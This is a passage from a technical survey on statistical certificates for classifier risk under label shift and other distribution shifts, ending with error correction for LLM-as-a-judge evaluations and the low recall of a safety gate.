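All three targets have a flagged share of 20%, but in the second one the high and medium scores imply different mixtures. To test for this with finite samples, the operator can put intervals around the six source rates and the three target shares and look for a mixture that satisfies them all. With exact binomial intervals and δ = 0.05 in total, the high scores allow at most about 20% positives, while the medium scores require at least 25%. No mixture fits, so the operator should reject label shift and withhold the certificate. If label shift holds, such a conflict arises with probability at most 0.05. Hoeffding intervals would be too wide to reveal the conflict in this example.

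The last target passes the test although its risk is also 0.20. The positives that still look like source positives make up 0.615 × 0.375 = 23.1% of the target, and everything else looks like source negatives. Its inputs therefore have exactly the distribution that label shift would produce with 23.1% positives, so neither finer scores nor the raw inputs would reveal the change. Passing a test of fit doesn't establish label shift, although failing one is evidence against it.

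Tests described as detecting label shift usually do not check whether the distribution of inputs within each class has changed. The detection method of Lipton and colleagues assumes that it has not, and compares the classifier's predictions in the source and the target to find out whether the class mixture has changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states the same assumption explicitly for its own test. Under this assumption, any deviation from the expected distribution must come from the class proportions.

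The condition matters for our filter. Its flagged share fell from 41% in the source sample to 20% in the target, so any such test would report a change. But the target mixture could still be half positive if the miss rate there were 0.62, and the risk would then be 0.32.

### Testing a proposed correction with labels

An operator who can label some target items can test the correction itself. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, describes a test for importance weights chosen in advance. It compares the source model with a version that the weights have corrected for the new mixture. After each new label, the test multiplies a score, which starts at 1, by the probability the corrected model gave that label divided by the probability the source model gave it.

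If the labels follow the source model's probabilities, each factor is 1 on average. The chance that the score ever exceeds 20 is then at most 5%, however often the operator checks it. The operator can therefore stop as soon as the score passes 20 and doesn't need to fix a sample size in advance.

For the filter, the proposed weights are 0.462 for positives and 1.538 for negatives. An unflagged item multiplies the score by 1.13 if it is negative and by 0.34 if it is positive. If label shift holds and 23.1% of the target is positive, the score should pass 20 after about 57 labels. But in the example with a miss rate of 0.50, about 23% of unflagged target items are positive, compared with 17% in the source sample. The score then tends to shrink, and the test is unlikely to support the correction.

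A score above 20 shows only that the corrected model predicts better than the source model. Choi warns that it supports the direction of the correction but doesn't measure the size of the shift. It also doesn't establish label shift. If the filter's target miss rate were 0.30 and it still flagged 20% of inputs, the true risk would be 0.094 and the plug-in estimate 0.062. The score would still grow on average and eventually pass 20.

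The weights must not depend on the labels used in the test, so an operator who estimates the weights from target data has to use different items for the test. The source model must also be calibrated. In Choi's simulations, which predict a numerical outcome instead of a class, each run had 200 outcomes, and the test gave false alarms in 3.25% of runs when the model was correct. The false-alarm rate rose to 36% when the real variance of the outcomes was twice what the model stated, and to 91% when it was four times as large. Proposing a shift of the wrong size made confirmation less likely but couldn't raise the false-alarm rate above its limit.

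### Two experiments with violated label shift

Li and colleagues tested their prediction sets in two settings where the label-shift assumption fails or probably fails. In the first, they trained classifiers on photographs of objects around cars in Singapore, such as pedestrians, barriers and trucks, and applied them to photographs from Boston, keeping 15 classes. The class mixture changed considerably. Trailers, for example, rose from 0.15% of objects to 3.8%, which gives them an importance weight of about 26.

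The prediction sets were meant to contain the true label 90% of the time. The Boston images have labels, so the true weights can be computed, but even sets built with those weights fell short of 90%. Under label shift they should have reached 90%, so the appearance of objects within at least some classes had probably changed too. Sets built from the matrix-constraint region stayed above 90%, because the region allows for sampling error in the weights. This makes the sets larger, which partly made up for the change within classes.

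The second experiment shows how this protection disappears. Li and colleagues simulated five classes of normally distributed points in two dimensions and increased the variance within every class by 20% in the target. They then varied the number of items used to estimate the weights:

| Items used to estimate the weights | True weights | Point estimate | Constraint region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 87.2% | 86.6% | 91.3% |
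| 500 | 87.3% | 87.1% | 91.1% |
| 5,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 50,000 | 87.3% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| 100,000 | 87.2% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

More data shrinks the region but doesn't correct the error caused by changes within the classes, so coverage falls towards that of the point estimate. Using the true weights instead of the estimated ones barely improves coverage, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the changes within classes rather than from a wrong mixture.

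The filter's certificate behaves the same way. At 0.109 it stays true until the target miss rate passes 0.34. With 10,000 labelled items per class it would be 0.080 and would fail above a miss rate of about 0.26. With unlimited data it would be 0.062, and any rise in the miss rate at the same flagged share would make it false. An operator who wants protection against within-class change therefore needs an explicit allowance for it, because the allowance for sampling error shrinks as data accumulates.

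### Mixture estimates that tolerate contamination

Some estimators of the mixture have guarantees that allow for limited violations of label shift. Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, study methods that describe each item by a list of numerical features. The tester averages the features over each source class and over the target, then finds the mixture of class averages closest to the target average. If the features record only the predicted class, the result is Black Box Shift Estimation with the requirement that no share be negative.

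When the inputs within a class change, the class's average features can move in two ways. They can move within the line or plane that runs through the source averages, or away from it at a right angle. The error in the estimated mixture is, with high probability, at most

(3ε_n + ε_m + √(2ε_n) · B⊥ + B∥) / √Δ,

where ε_n and ε_m are the sampling errors in the source and target averages and Δ measures how far apart the class averages are. B∥ measures movement within the plane, and B⊥ measures how far the target average lies from the mixtures of source averages. The B⊥ term disappears as the source sample grows. The B∥ term remains, however much data the tester collects.

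For the confusion matrix, B⊥ is always zero. With two classes, the flagged and unflagged shares add up to 1, so every target average lies on the line through the two class averages. Any change that affects the outputs moves the target average along this line and biases the estimate. This is the same limitation as having one equation for one unknown.

Richer features can make the estimated class shares less sensitive to contamination by a novel class. Dussap and colleagues let the estimated shares add up to less than 1, leaving the remainder for the contaminating items. They compute the features with a Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that drops quickly with distance. If the contamination is far from all the source classes, its average feature vector is nearly perpendicular to theirs, so it hardly affects the estimated shares.

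They tested this on simulated data with five normally distributed classes and up to 30% contamination. The Gaussian-kernel method was clearly the most accurate when the contamination was spread evenly over the data range or formed a new class far from the known ones. It lost this advantage when the new class lay among the known ones. They then tested it on measurements of blood cells in ten categories, removing one category at a time from the source. The Gaussian-kernel method again did best, by the widest margin when the missing category was common.

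Lecestre proves a guarantee for the maximum likelihood method that holds whatever the contaminating items look like. If λ₀ is their share of the target, m the number of target items and K the number of known classes, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

C · (sum of absolute errors in the class shares)² ≤ λ₀ + (K ln(m/K) + ξ) / m.

This form assumes that the source model's class probabilities are correct and that the known classes' distributions are linearly independent, meaning no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. The constant C depends on how well separated the classes are. The bound applies to the class mixture among the uncontaminated items, so if the contamination consists of positives that have changed, the estimate isn't meant to include them.

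Because the bound applies to the squared error, even a little contamination can matter. If C were 1, contamination of 1% would allow an error of 0.10, and 4% would allow 0.20, before any sampling error. With two classes and 5,000 target items, the term K ln(m/K)/m is about 0.003, so contamination has a negligible effect only when it is well below 0.3%. Lecestre's analysis also covers class distributions that are estimated from the source and don't quite match the target. The largest squared Hellinger distance between an estimated and a true class distribution then replaces λ₀.

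Both guarantees cover the mixture but not the class-conditional errors. In the filter example, a perfect estimate of the mixture would still give a risk of 0.0875 instead of the correct 0.20. A certificate that uses a robust estimate must still allow for changed errors within the known classes and for novel items.

### When the labels and a few features change together

Sometimes a recorded feature explains the change within a class. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a company that predicts which customers will leave. Two years later, more customers are leaving in some US states and fewer in others. Among customers in the same state with the same outcome, the other features have the same distribution as before.

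Under sparse joint shift, the labels and at most m features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and those m features stays the same. Label shift is the special case m = 0. Sparse joint shift also includes covariate shift if the joint distribution of the label and the remaining features given those m features stays the same.

This could account for the filter's higher miss rate. Suppose its items come in two formats, A and B, and it misses most positives in format B. With made-up figures, and with negatives split evenly between the formats in both populations:

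| | Format A | Format B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.20 in the source, 0.50 in the target |
| False-alarm rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Share of source positives | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of target positives | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Flagged share of target items | 32.2% | 9.5% | 20% |
| Target risk | 0.030 | 0.347 | 0.200 |

An operator who ignores the format again gets 23.1% positives and a risk of 0.062. If each item's format is recorded, the operator can correct each format separately, as with the groups in the section on estimation. This gives 32.4% positives in format A, 41.9% in format B and the correct overall risk of 0.20. The estimate for format B is much less precise, because its denominator is only 0.18 and the source has only 200 positives in that format. With 1,000 source items per class and 5,000 target items, its standard error is 0.076,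 compared with 0.012 for format A.

The operator may not know which features have changed. SEES, a method by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, looks for weights that make the source inputs match the target inputs, where each weight depends only on the label and a few features. It then applies these weights to the source mistakes to estimate the change in performance. On real datasets with natural shifts, its performance estimates had up to 66% less error than those of standard methods.

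Their identifiability theorem gives conditions under which only one joint distribution of inputs and labels fits the target inputs. For any candidate set of changed features, the features outside both that set and the true set must still distinguish the classes, meaning that the classes' distributions over them must be linearly independent once the features in both sets are fixed. If more than half the features may change, the two sets together can cover every feature, leaving none to distinguish the classes. The theorem assumes the distributions are known, so it doesn't provide the allowance for sampling error that a certificate needs.

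*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) examines when the assumption still holds for a larger set of features. Adding features to the correct set keeps the assumption true, but it leaves fewer features to distinguish the classes and fewer source items for each combination. Leaving out a feature that has changed can bring back the original error. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* describes finding the right features without guidance from theory as an open problem, and questions the search methods that Chen, Zaharia and Zou proposed.

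*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) makes the related assumption that the probability of each label given some chosen features may change, but the distribution of the remaining features given the label and the chosen features stays the same. There can be many chosen features, but the user still has to specify them.

Another relaxation lets every feature change, provided that all classes change in the same way. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) assumes that the shift multiplies the density of each input x by the same factor h(x) in every class. This could describe a new camera that makes dark images more common by the same factor in all classes, but not the filter example, where only the positives change. The importance weights are a function of the input multiplied by a function of the label. *Invariance assumptions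 for class distribution estimation* finds that the target inputs don't identify weights of this form without further constraints, so the user has to restrict which functions h are possible before seeing the target.

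## What unlabelled data cannot settle, and what target labels buy

Every remedy for within-class change requires an assumption about the target, such as the size of the change or the features that explain it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. If we know exactly the source distribution of inputs and labels and the target distribution of inputs, we can compute an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if our assumptions about the shift uniquely determine the probability of each label given each input in the target population.

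One direction is easy. If we know the label probabilities, we can average the classifier's chance of being wrong over the target inputs. For the other direction, imagine two worlds that both satisfy the assumptions and have the same source and the same target inputs, but different target labels. With two classes, there is then a region A in which positives are more common in one world, say the first. Take one classifier that flags nothing in A and another that flags everything in A but otherwise gives the same answers. The second classifier's accuracy exceeds the first's by

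P(A) · (2s − 1),

where s is the share of positives among the items in A. Since s is larger in the first world, this difference is larger there too. So at least one of the two classifiers must have a different accuracy in the two worlds, although the available data are the same in both.

The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, and particular classifiers can be exceptions. For example, a classifier that flags items by tossing a fair coin has a risk of 0.5 whatever the labels are.

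This also applies to the filter. The two targets in the previous section have identical inputs, but one has 23.1% positives and a risk of 0.062, while the other has 37.5% positives and a risk of 0.20.

More unlabelled items don't help, because they only improve the estimate of the target input distribution, which is the same in both worlds. Any procedure that uses no target labels therefore has the same output distribution in both. If the operator's assumptions allow both of the filter's targets, a valid certificate must be at least 0.20 with probability 0.95, even when the true risk is 0.062. The same limit applies to the learners that may refuse, and it appears in their bounds as the unknown term λ.

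### Choosing between label shift and covariate shift

An operator who is sure that the shift is either label shift or covariate shift may still be unable to tell which. Garg and colleagues show this with two normal distributions. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose negatives have mean 0 and positives have mean 2, both with standard deviation 1, and half the source is positive. The target inputs follow a mixture of 90% of the first distribution and 10% of the second.

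Under label shift, 10% of the target is positive. Under covariate shift, each input keeps its source probability of being positive, and averaging these probabilities over the target inputs gives 28%. A classifier that flags nothing therefore has a risk of 0.10 under label shift and 0.28 under covariate shift. A classifier that flags inputs above 1 has a risk of 0.159 under both, so Garg and colleagues' claim that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier is too strong. But an operator can't count on having a classifier whose risk is the same under both assumptions.

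Some methods still predict target accuracy well in practice. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source items below it equals the classifier's source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target items below that threshold. On image and text datasets with several kinds of shift, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it would give the same estimate for both of the filter's targets, so it can't certify the risk of either without a further assumption.

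### The cost of covering both worlds

Adding more candidate labels to a prediction set can always make it valid, so the effect of not knowing which possible target population is the real one can be measured by the number of extra labels in the set. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies sets that must contain the true label for at least a share 1 − α of the examples in every class, not just over the population as a whole, using a separate score threshold for each class.

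They construct two targets with the same inputs. In the first, class c occurs only in a region B, where its scores are low. In the second, it also makes up everything in another region A, where its scores are high. A method without target labels can't tell which target it has. To cover class c in the second target, it must include c in most of the sets for inputs in A, and in the first target all of those inclusions are unnecessary. If A holds a share m of the target and the members of class c in B hold a share μ, the average set in the first target contains at least

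m(θ − α)/θ, where θ = m/(m + μ),

more labels than it needs to. For example, if m is 0.20, μ is 0.05 and α is 0.10, then θ is 0.8. The method must include c for at least 87.5% of the inputs in A, and the average set has at least 0.175 unnecessary labels.

The theorem doesn't apply if an assumption rules out one of the two targets. Label shift is such an assumption, because it fixes the distribution of scores within each class. Han and colleagues checked this on simulated data with 10 and 60 classes and two kinds of score, aiming for 90% coverage. They chose each class's threshold from source labels alone and changed only the class mixture. Overall coverage in the target population was 90.0% to 90.2%, and coverage in the worst class was 88.7% to 89.2%. A control that reweighted the source by its inputs, as if the shift were covariate shift, covered only 80% to 87% of its worst class.

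Real shifts gave less predictable results. On photographs with added noise, calibrating each class separately on the source data raised coverage of the worst class from 39% to 67%, still far below 90%. When an action-recognition system was applied to recordings from a different sensor, overall coverage was about 50% and coverage of the worst class was almost zero.

### Certifying the risk from target labels alone

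Applying the first section's intervals for a proportion to the error rate in a random sample of labelled target items gives a certificate directly. This certificate needs no assumption about the source, the class mixture or novel classes, though the labellers must be able to recognise a novel class. It covers future items only if they come from the same target population.

Label shift gave the filter a certificate of 0.109 with Hoeffding intervals. Suppose its true risk is 0.062. To get the same number from target labels, the operator needs

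√(ln(1/0.05) / 2n) ≈ 0.048,

which gives n ≈ 660. The exact binomial limit needs far fewer. If the filter gets 8 of 130 items wrong, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit is already 0.109. Exact intervals also improve the source-based certificate, however, to 0.082, and about 520 target labels are needed to match that. The following table assumes δ = 0.05 and a sample with close to the expected number of mistakes.

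| Certificate to match | What it requires without target labels | Target labels, Hoeffding | Target labels, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.243 | Label shift, source labels | 46 | 18 |
| 0.109 | Label shift, source labels, unlabelled target items | 660 | 130 |
| 0.082 | The same, with exact intervals | 3,600 | 520 |

So if we use exact limits throughout, the operator needs about 520 fewer target labels under the label shift assumption. Whether that is a lot depends on the cost of a label. A content moderator might label 520 items in a day, but 520 diagnoses by a physician could be expensive.

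A sample can also contain more mistakes than expected. With 12 mistakes in 130 items, about one and a half standard deviations above the average, the limit would be about 0.145. An operator who needs a certificate of 0.109 should therefore plan for more than 130 labels.

When label shift fails, the source-based certificate can be too low, and target labels can reveal this. In the target where the filter misses half the positives, the true risk is 0.20, but the source-based certificate usually stays near 0.109. A sample of 130 labelled target items would contain about 26 mistakes, giving an upper limit of 0.267 and a lower limit of about 0.144. Because that lower limit is above the source-based certificate, the operator should discard the certificate. Quoting whichever of the two certificates is lower would still rely on label shift, because the lower one can be false when that assumption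 fails.

### Choosing which items to label

If mistakes are rare, most items in a random sample are ones the classifier gets right. An operator can sometimes do better with stratified sampling, which means dividing the target into groups using information available before labelling, such as the classifier's confidence, and sampling each group at its own rate. If group g makes up a share W_g of the target and has an error rate r_g, the risk is

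Σ_g W_g · r_g.

Suppose 20% of target items have doubtful scores and an error rate of 0.25, while the other 80% have clear scores and an error rate of 0.015. The risk is again 0.062. Splitting the labels equally between the two groups gives an estimate as precise as a simple random sample with 1.7 times as many labels.

A certificate may not keep this advantage. Suppose the operator labels 65 items from each group and finds 16 mistakes among the doubtful ones and one among the clear ones. If each exact limit may fail with probability 0.025, the weighted sum of the two limits is 0.14, which is worse than the 0.109 from a simple random sample of 130. The sum is higher because it allows for unlucky samples in both groups at once. A normal approximation for the weighted sum would keep the gain in precision, but its failure probability would be only approximate.

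When each group gets its own exact limit, stratifying helps if nearly all the mistakes are in a small group. Suppose the classifier is wrong on half of a doubtful 1% of the target and on almost nothing else, so its risk is 0.005. A random sample of 2,000 items with 10 mistakes gives an upper limit of 0.0085. If the operator instead labels 200 doubtful items and finds 100 mistakes, and labels 1,800 others and finds none, the limit is 0.0078. A wrong guess about where the mistakes are makes the stratified limit larger but still valid, because the labelled items are a random sample of each group.

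An operator can't stratify the target by true class, since the class is unknown until somebody labels the item. This makes guarantees for every class expensive. The method of Han and colleagues sets each class's threshold from target labels, using an exact binomial limit with failure probability δ/(2K) for each of K classes. It needs

ln(δ/(2K)) / ln(1 − α)

labels from a class, rounded up, before it can set a finite threshold. Below that number it includes the class in every prediction set, which is valid but tells the user nothing. For 60 classes, 90% coverage and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 74 labels per class.

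For 345 classes, the minimum is 91 labels per class, or 31,395 in total if the classes are equally common. In a simulation where the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, a random sample of that size left an average of 59% of the classes without a finite threshold.

Making prediction sets small as well as valid requires more target labels. Han and colleagues prove that keeping the coverage of each of the K classes between 1 − α and 1 − α + η requires on the order of K log K / η² labels in total when the number from each class is fixed in advance. Halving the permitted excess η therefore quadruples the number of labels needed. Unlimited source data and unlabelled target data don't change this rate in the worst case. In the paper's experiment with recordings of 60 actions, the guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration when each class had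 79 target labels, and 2.3 times as large when each had 149.

### Combining source and target labels

Source labels can reduce the number of target labels needed, but some ways of using them make the result depend on the shift assumption. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban (2023), in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift*, start from the plain error rate on the labelled target data, which converges to the target risk under any shift. Source data can improve this estimate only under an assumption linking the two populations, and the paper derives estimators with the smallest possible large-sample variance under various such assumptions, including label shift and covariate shift.

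For the filter under label shift, the combined estimator essentially pools the source and target labels to estimate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and uses the target labels alone for the class shares. If the operator has 130 target labels, adding the 2,000 source labels reduces the standard error of the estimated risk from 0.021 to 0.008. With target labels alone, the operator would need about 900 to reach the same standard error.

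The gain disappears if label shift is false. When the filter misses half the target positives, the pooled miss rate is only about 0.21 because the source has many more positives. The estimated risk is then about 0.093 instead of 0.20, and adding source labels narrows the uncertainty around the estimate without making it more accurate. Qiu and colleagues also show that, under some assumptions, the combined estimator can fail to converge as the samples grow when label shift is false and the source contains inputs that the target never produces.

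They propose a test that compares the two estimates. Its statistic is

(combined estimate − target-only estimate) / √(SE₁² − SE₂²),

where SE₁ is the standard error of the target-only estimate and SE₂ that of the combined one. If the assumption holds, this is approximately a standard normal variable in large samples. With 130 target labels and a miss rate of 0.50, its typical value is about −3.2, so the operator would probably notice the problem. If the miss rate were 0.30, the true risk would be 0.094 and the combined estimate about 0.069, but the statistic would typically be only about −1.1. A test at the 5% level would then detect the failure less than one time in five. The test can also miss a violation that leaves this particular risk estimate correct, though such a violation is harmless if the risk is all the operator wants to know.

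A safer way to use the source adapts the estimator of Lee, Ma and Zhao from the section on estimation. The operator again averages r(x), a prediction of the classifier's mistakes learned from source data, over all target items. But the correction for errors in r now comes from a randomly chosen, labelled subset of the target items instead of from reweighted source items. The estimate needs the labelled and unlabelled items to have the same distribution of inputs, which the random choice guarantees. Qiu and colleagues prove that this kind of estimator converges to the target risk even when r is wrong, and note that prediction-powered inference is essentially a version of it. Prediction-powered inference went wrong for the filter earlier because its labelled items came from the source.

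The benefit depends on how well r predicts the mistakes. In the example with doubtful and clear scores, correct error rates for the two groups would reduce the labels needed by about 15%. If the error rates from the source are badly wrong, the estimate can be less precise than the plain error rate, but it still converges to the true error rate. Its usual confidence interval is a large-sample approximation, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense.

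### Reusing a source model

Another option is to keep a model trained on the source data and use target labels to find where it fails. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) does this in three steps.

1. Split the labelled target items into two parts.
2. On the first part, train an "audit model" that predicts whether the old model is right about a given input.
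3. Use both models to build prediction sets, and choose the threshold for the sets on the second part.

Because the threshold comes from target labels, the sets contain the true label at the chosen rate under any shift. The source data affect the result only through the old model. If that model has become useless, the sets grow larger but remain valid. As with the drone's alarm system, the guarantee holds on average over repeated samples.

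Average coverage can hide failures on difficult inputs. In one experiment on tissue images, 90% of the target came from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% came from another hospital. With 200 to 2,000 target labels, ordinary conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell well short on images where the old model was unreliable. Using the audit model improved coverage on those images with prediction sets of similar size.

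One version of the method guarantees coverage within the groups that the audit model identifies as reliable or unreliable. For the truly reliable or unreliable group, the guarantee falls by

(1 + α) · (share of target items put in the wrong group) / (share of target items in the group).

If the unreliable group makes up 10% of the target, the audit model misplaces 2% of all items, and α is 0.10, then the guaranteed coverage of that group falls from 90% to 68%. Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation. A good audit model is harder to train when target labels are scarce, because the labels have to be split.

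### How many target labels a source can replace

Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, ask how much source data can help in training a new classifier for the target. They measure its excess risk, the amount by which its risk exceeds the lowest achievable one. In their model, the source labels contain a signal of strength s in the same direction as the target's, and a tilt of at most τ in other directions. With n target labels and m source labels, the best achievable excess risk is, up to constant factors,

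1 / (n + ms²/(1 + mτ²)).

The second term in the denominator is the number of target labels that the source labels are worth. If s is 1 and τ is 0.1, then 1,000 source labels are worth about 91 target labels, but a million are worth only about 100. The term cannot exceed s²/τ², because even perfect knowledge of the source leaves the direction of the tilt unknown. With no tilt and s = 1, each source label would be worth one target label.

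The operator usually knows neither s nor τ, so Chen and Feng propose a method that uses the source data to pick a candidate classifier, tests it on separate target data, and trains on target data alone if the candidate fails. The method achieves the best rate up to a logarithmic factor. Even if the source is unrelated to the target or misleading, it learns at the rate of target-only training, up to the same factor. This guarantee holds for any independent source, but the target must still fit their model.

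The result describes how fast the excess risk falls and has unspecified constants, so it doesn't give an upper limit on the risk of the classifier the method returns. To certify that classifier, the operator needs target labels that weren't used to train or select it.

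## Evidence from language-model judges and safety filters

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. They also use classifiers to block harmful requests and replies. In both cases, they usually measure error rates on one collection of items and use the classifier on another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that a team normally collects its human-labelled answers in advance, and may choose them to study the judge's mistakes. The answers it later wants graded arrive in batches, each with its own share of correct ones. Requests that a system wasn't built to handle can also become more common. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, found that these out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of their evaluation data from CLINC150,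 a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, but 18.18% of the official CLINC150 test set.

### Correcting a judge's score

Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model gets half its questions right, the judge passes 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60% of its answers, so the raw score is ten points too high. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the raw score is 84%, which is six points too low. The two kinds of mistake cancel only at an accuracy of 75%.

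If we call correct answers positives, the tested model's accuracy is π, the share of positives in the target population. Lee and colleagues estimate it with the Rogan–Gladen formula from the section on estimation. The class mixture is the final result here, whereas for the filter it was an intermediate step in calculating the risk. The formula requires a slightly weaker assumption than label shift, because only the distribution of the judge's outputs within each class must be the same in the source and target data.

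Lee and colleagues' confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, with small adjustments. The calculation adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to the labelled answers of each class, and about two of each to the unlabelled answers. Without these additions, if a judge made no mistakes in a small sample, its error rates would appear to be known exactly. They tested the interval using the judge described above, with 1,000 answers to grade and 200 human-labelled ones, repeating the test 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies. The interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every accuracy, while an interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies.

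If the observed pass rates are 60%, 90% and 30%, with 100 labelled answers in each class, this interval runs from 0.39 to 0.60. Exact binomial intervals combined by the union bound give 0.26 to 0.73, which is more than twice as wide, but only this second interval has a guarantee at these sample sizes.

Lee and colleagues then simulated a change of mixture. They held the tested model's accuracy at 0.5 and varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75, without changing the judge's pass rates within each class. From those rates we can calculate what each method would report with unlimited data:

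| Method | 25% of labelled answers correct | 50% correct | 75% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy in the labelled set | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Shares correct among passed and failed labelled answers, applied to the new ones | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the simulation, too, only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased across the whole range. This property also lets a team choose how many correct and wrong answers to label. Lee and colleagues label about ten answers per class as a pilot, then give more of the remaining labels to the class that contributes more uncertainty, which shortens the interval.

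They also applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the nominal 95% intervals for six models' win rates were 0.18 to 0.27 wide and contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. Because each split divided one pool at random, this experiment didn't test the method under a changed class mixture.

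Correcting the judge's scores can also add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, correction lowered the share of splits in which the scores ranked the six models correctly from 86% to 46%. With Gemini 3 Flash, correction raised that share from 0% to 37%.

A team that can label answers from the target could use those labels without a judge. Suppose the judge is right with the same probability q on correct and wrong answers, half the answers are correct, and judging is free. The variance of the corrected estimate is then 4q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)² times that of the plain average of the same number of human labels. This ratio is below 1 only if q exceeds about 0.854. For the same variance, using the judge takes 44% fewer human labels at q = 0.9 but 78% more at q = 0.8. None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons,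 though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons.

### Error rates that depend on the model judged

The Rogan–Gladen formula suggests an economical way to compare models: measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for every other model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can fail. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct one. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. On biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

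| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that the judge passed | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Wrong answers that the judge passed | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| True accuracy | 0.766 | 0.718 |
| Accuracy estimated with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | 0.577 |

Gemma was better than Qwen by 0.048, but the comparison corrected with Qwen's error rates put Gemma behind by 0.330 (95% interval 0.194 to 0.493). The raw scores put Gemma behind by only 0.127, so the correction made the mistake larger. This is a case of within-class change. The bias formula from the section on within-class change predicts an error of −0.46 for Gemma, and the actual error was −0.52.

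The filter's denominator, 1 − a − b, equals Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, a difference of 0.05 in the models' accuracies changes the judge's pass rate by only 0.05 × J. At J = 0.1, this is half a percentage point. A small J therefore magnifies errors in a comparison, as it does in a single estimate.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with confidence intervals. For the biology questions the difference was −0.289 and its interval excluded zero by a wide margin, a clear sign that the models shouldn't share error rates. For the mathematics questions, with the same judge, the interval ran from −0.253 to 0.016, so it included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate on these questions, with Gemma ahead by 0.003. Yet the comparison with shared error rates put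 Gemma behind by 0.089, and its interval excluded zero. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero may just mean that the calibration sample is small, so it can't justify sharing error rates.

Calibrating each model separately removes this source of bias, but the formula is still unstable when J is low. With separate calibration, the interval for the biology comparison ran from −0.635 to 0.528. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference that gives the judge less weight when its outputs are only weakly related to the true labels. In simulations with a true difference of 0.05, PPI++ intervals had close to 95% coverage at every value of J tested. Rogan–Gladen intervals with shared calibration covered the true difference less than 95% of the time, even at moderate J and when the two models' J values differed by only 0.05. On the biology questions,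 though, PPI++ put Gemma ahead by 0.149, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.237. The direction was correct, but the interval did not contain the true difference.

Fiedler's advice and that of Lee and colleagues suit different kinds of change. PPI++ requires labelled answers from each model in the population of interest, and it can be biased if the share of correct answers among them differs from the share in the target population. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works if that share changes, provided the error rates stay the same. A team that changes both the tested model and the questions may lose both guarantees unless it labels new answers.

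### A gate that raised no alarms

A low alarm rate may mean that a system rarely fails or that its judge misses most failures. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an assistant that takes food and drink orders over several messages. Its evaluation system combined a language-model judge with a gate that marks each conversation as passed or failed. Human reviewers read the same conversations in full. In one batch, they found nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them, a recall of 22%. Zhang and colleagues put recall across batches at about 18%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the gate marked none as failed, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects.

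With no alarms, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the true defect rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an alarm rate of zero can't bound the true defect rate without independent human data. This is correct if the gate's recall is unknown, but a known recall would give a bound. Suppose the gate caught each defective conversation with probability 0.2. Zero alarms in 100 conversations would then give an upper bound of 0.030 on the alarm rate at δ = 0.05, and so an upper bound of 0.030/0.2 = 15% on the defect rate.

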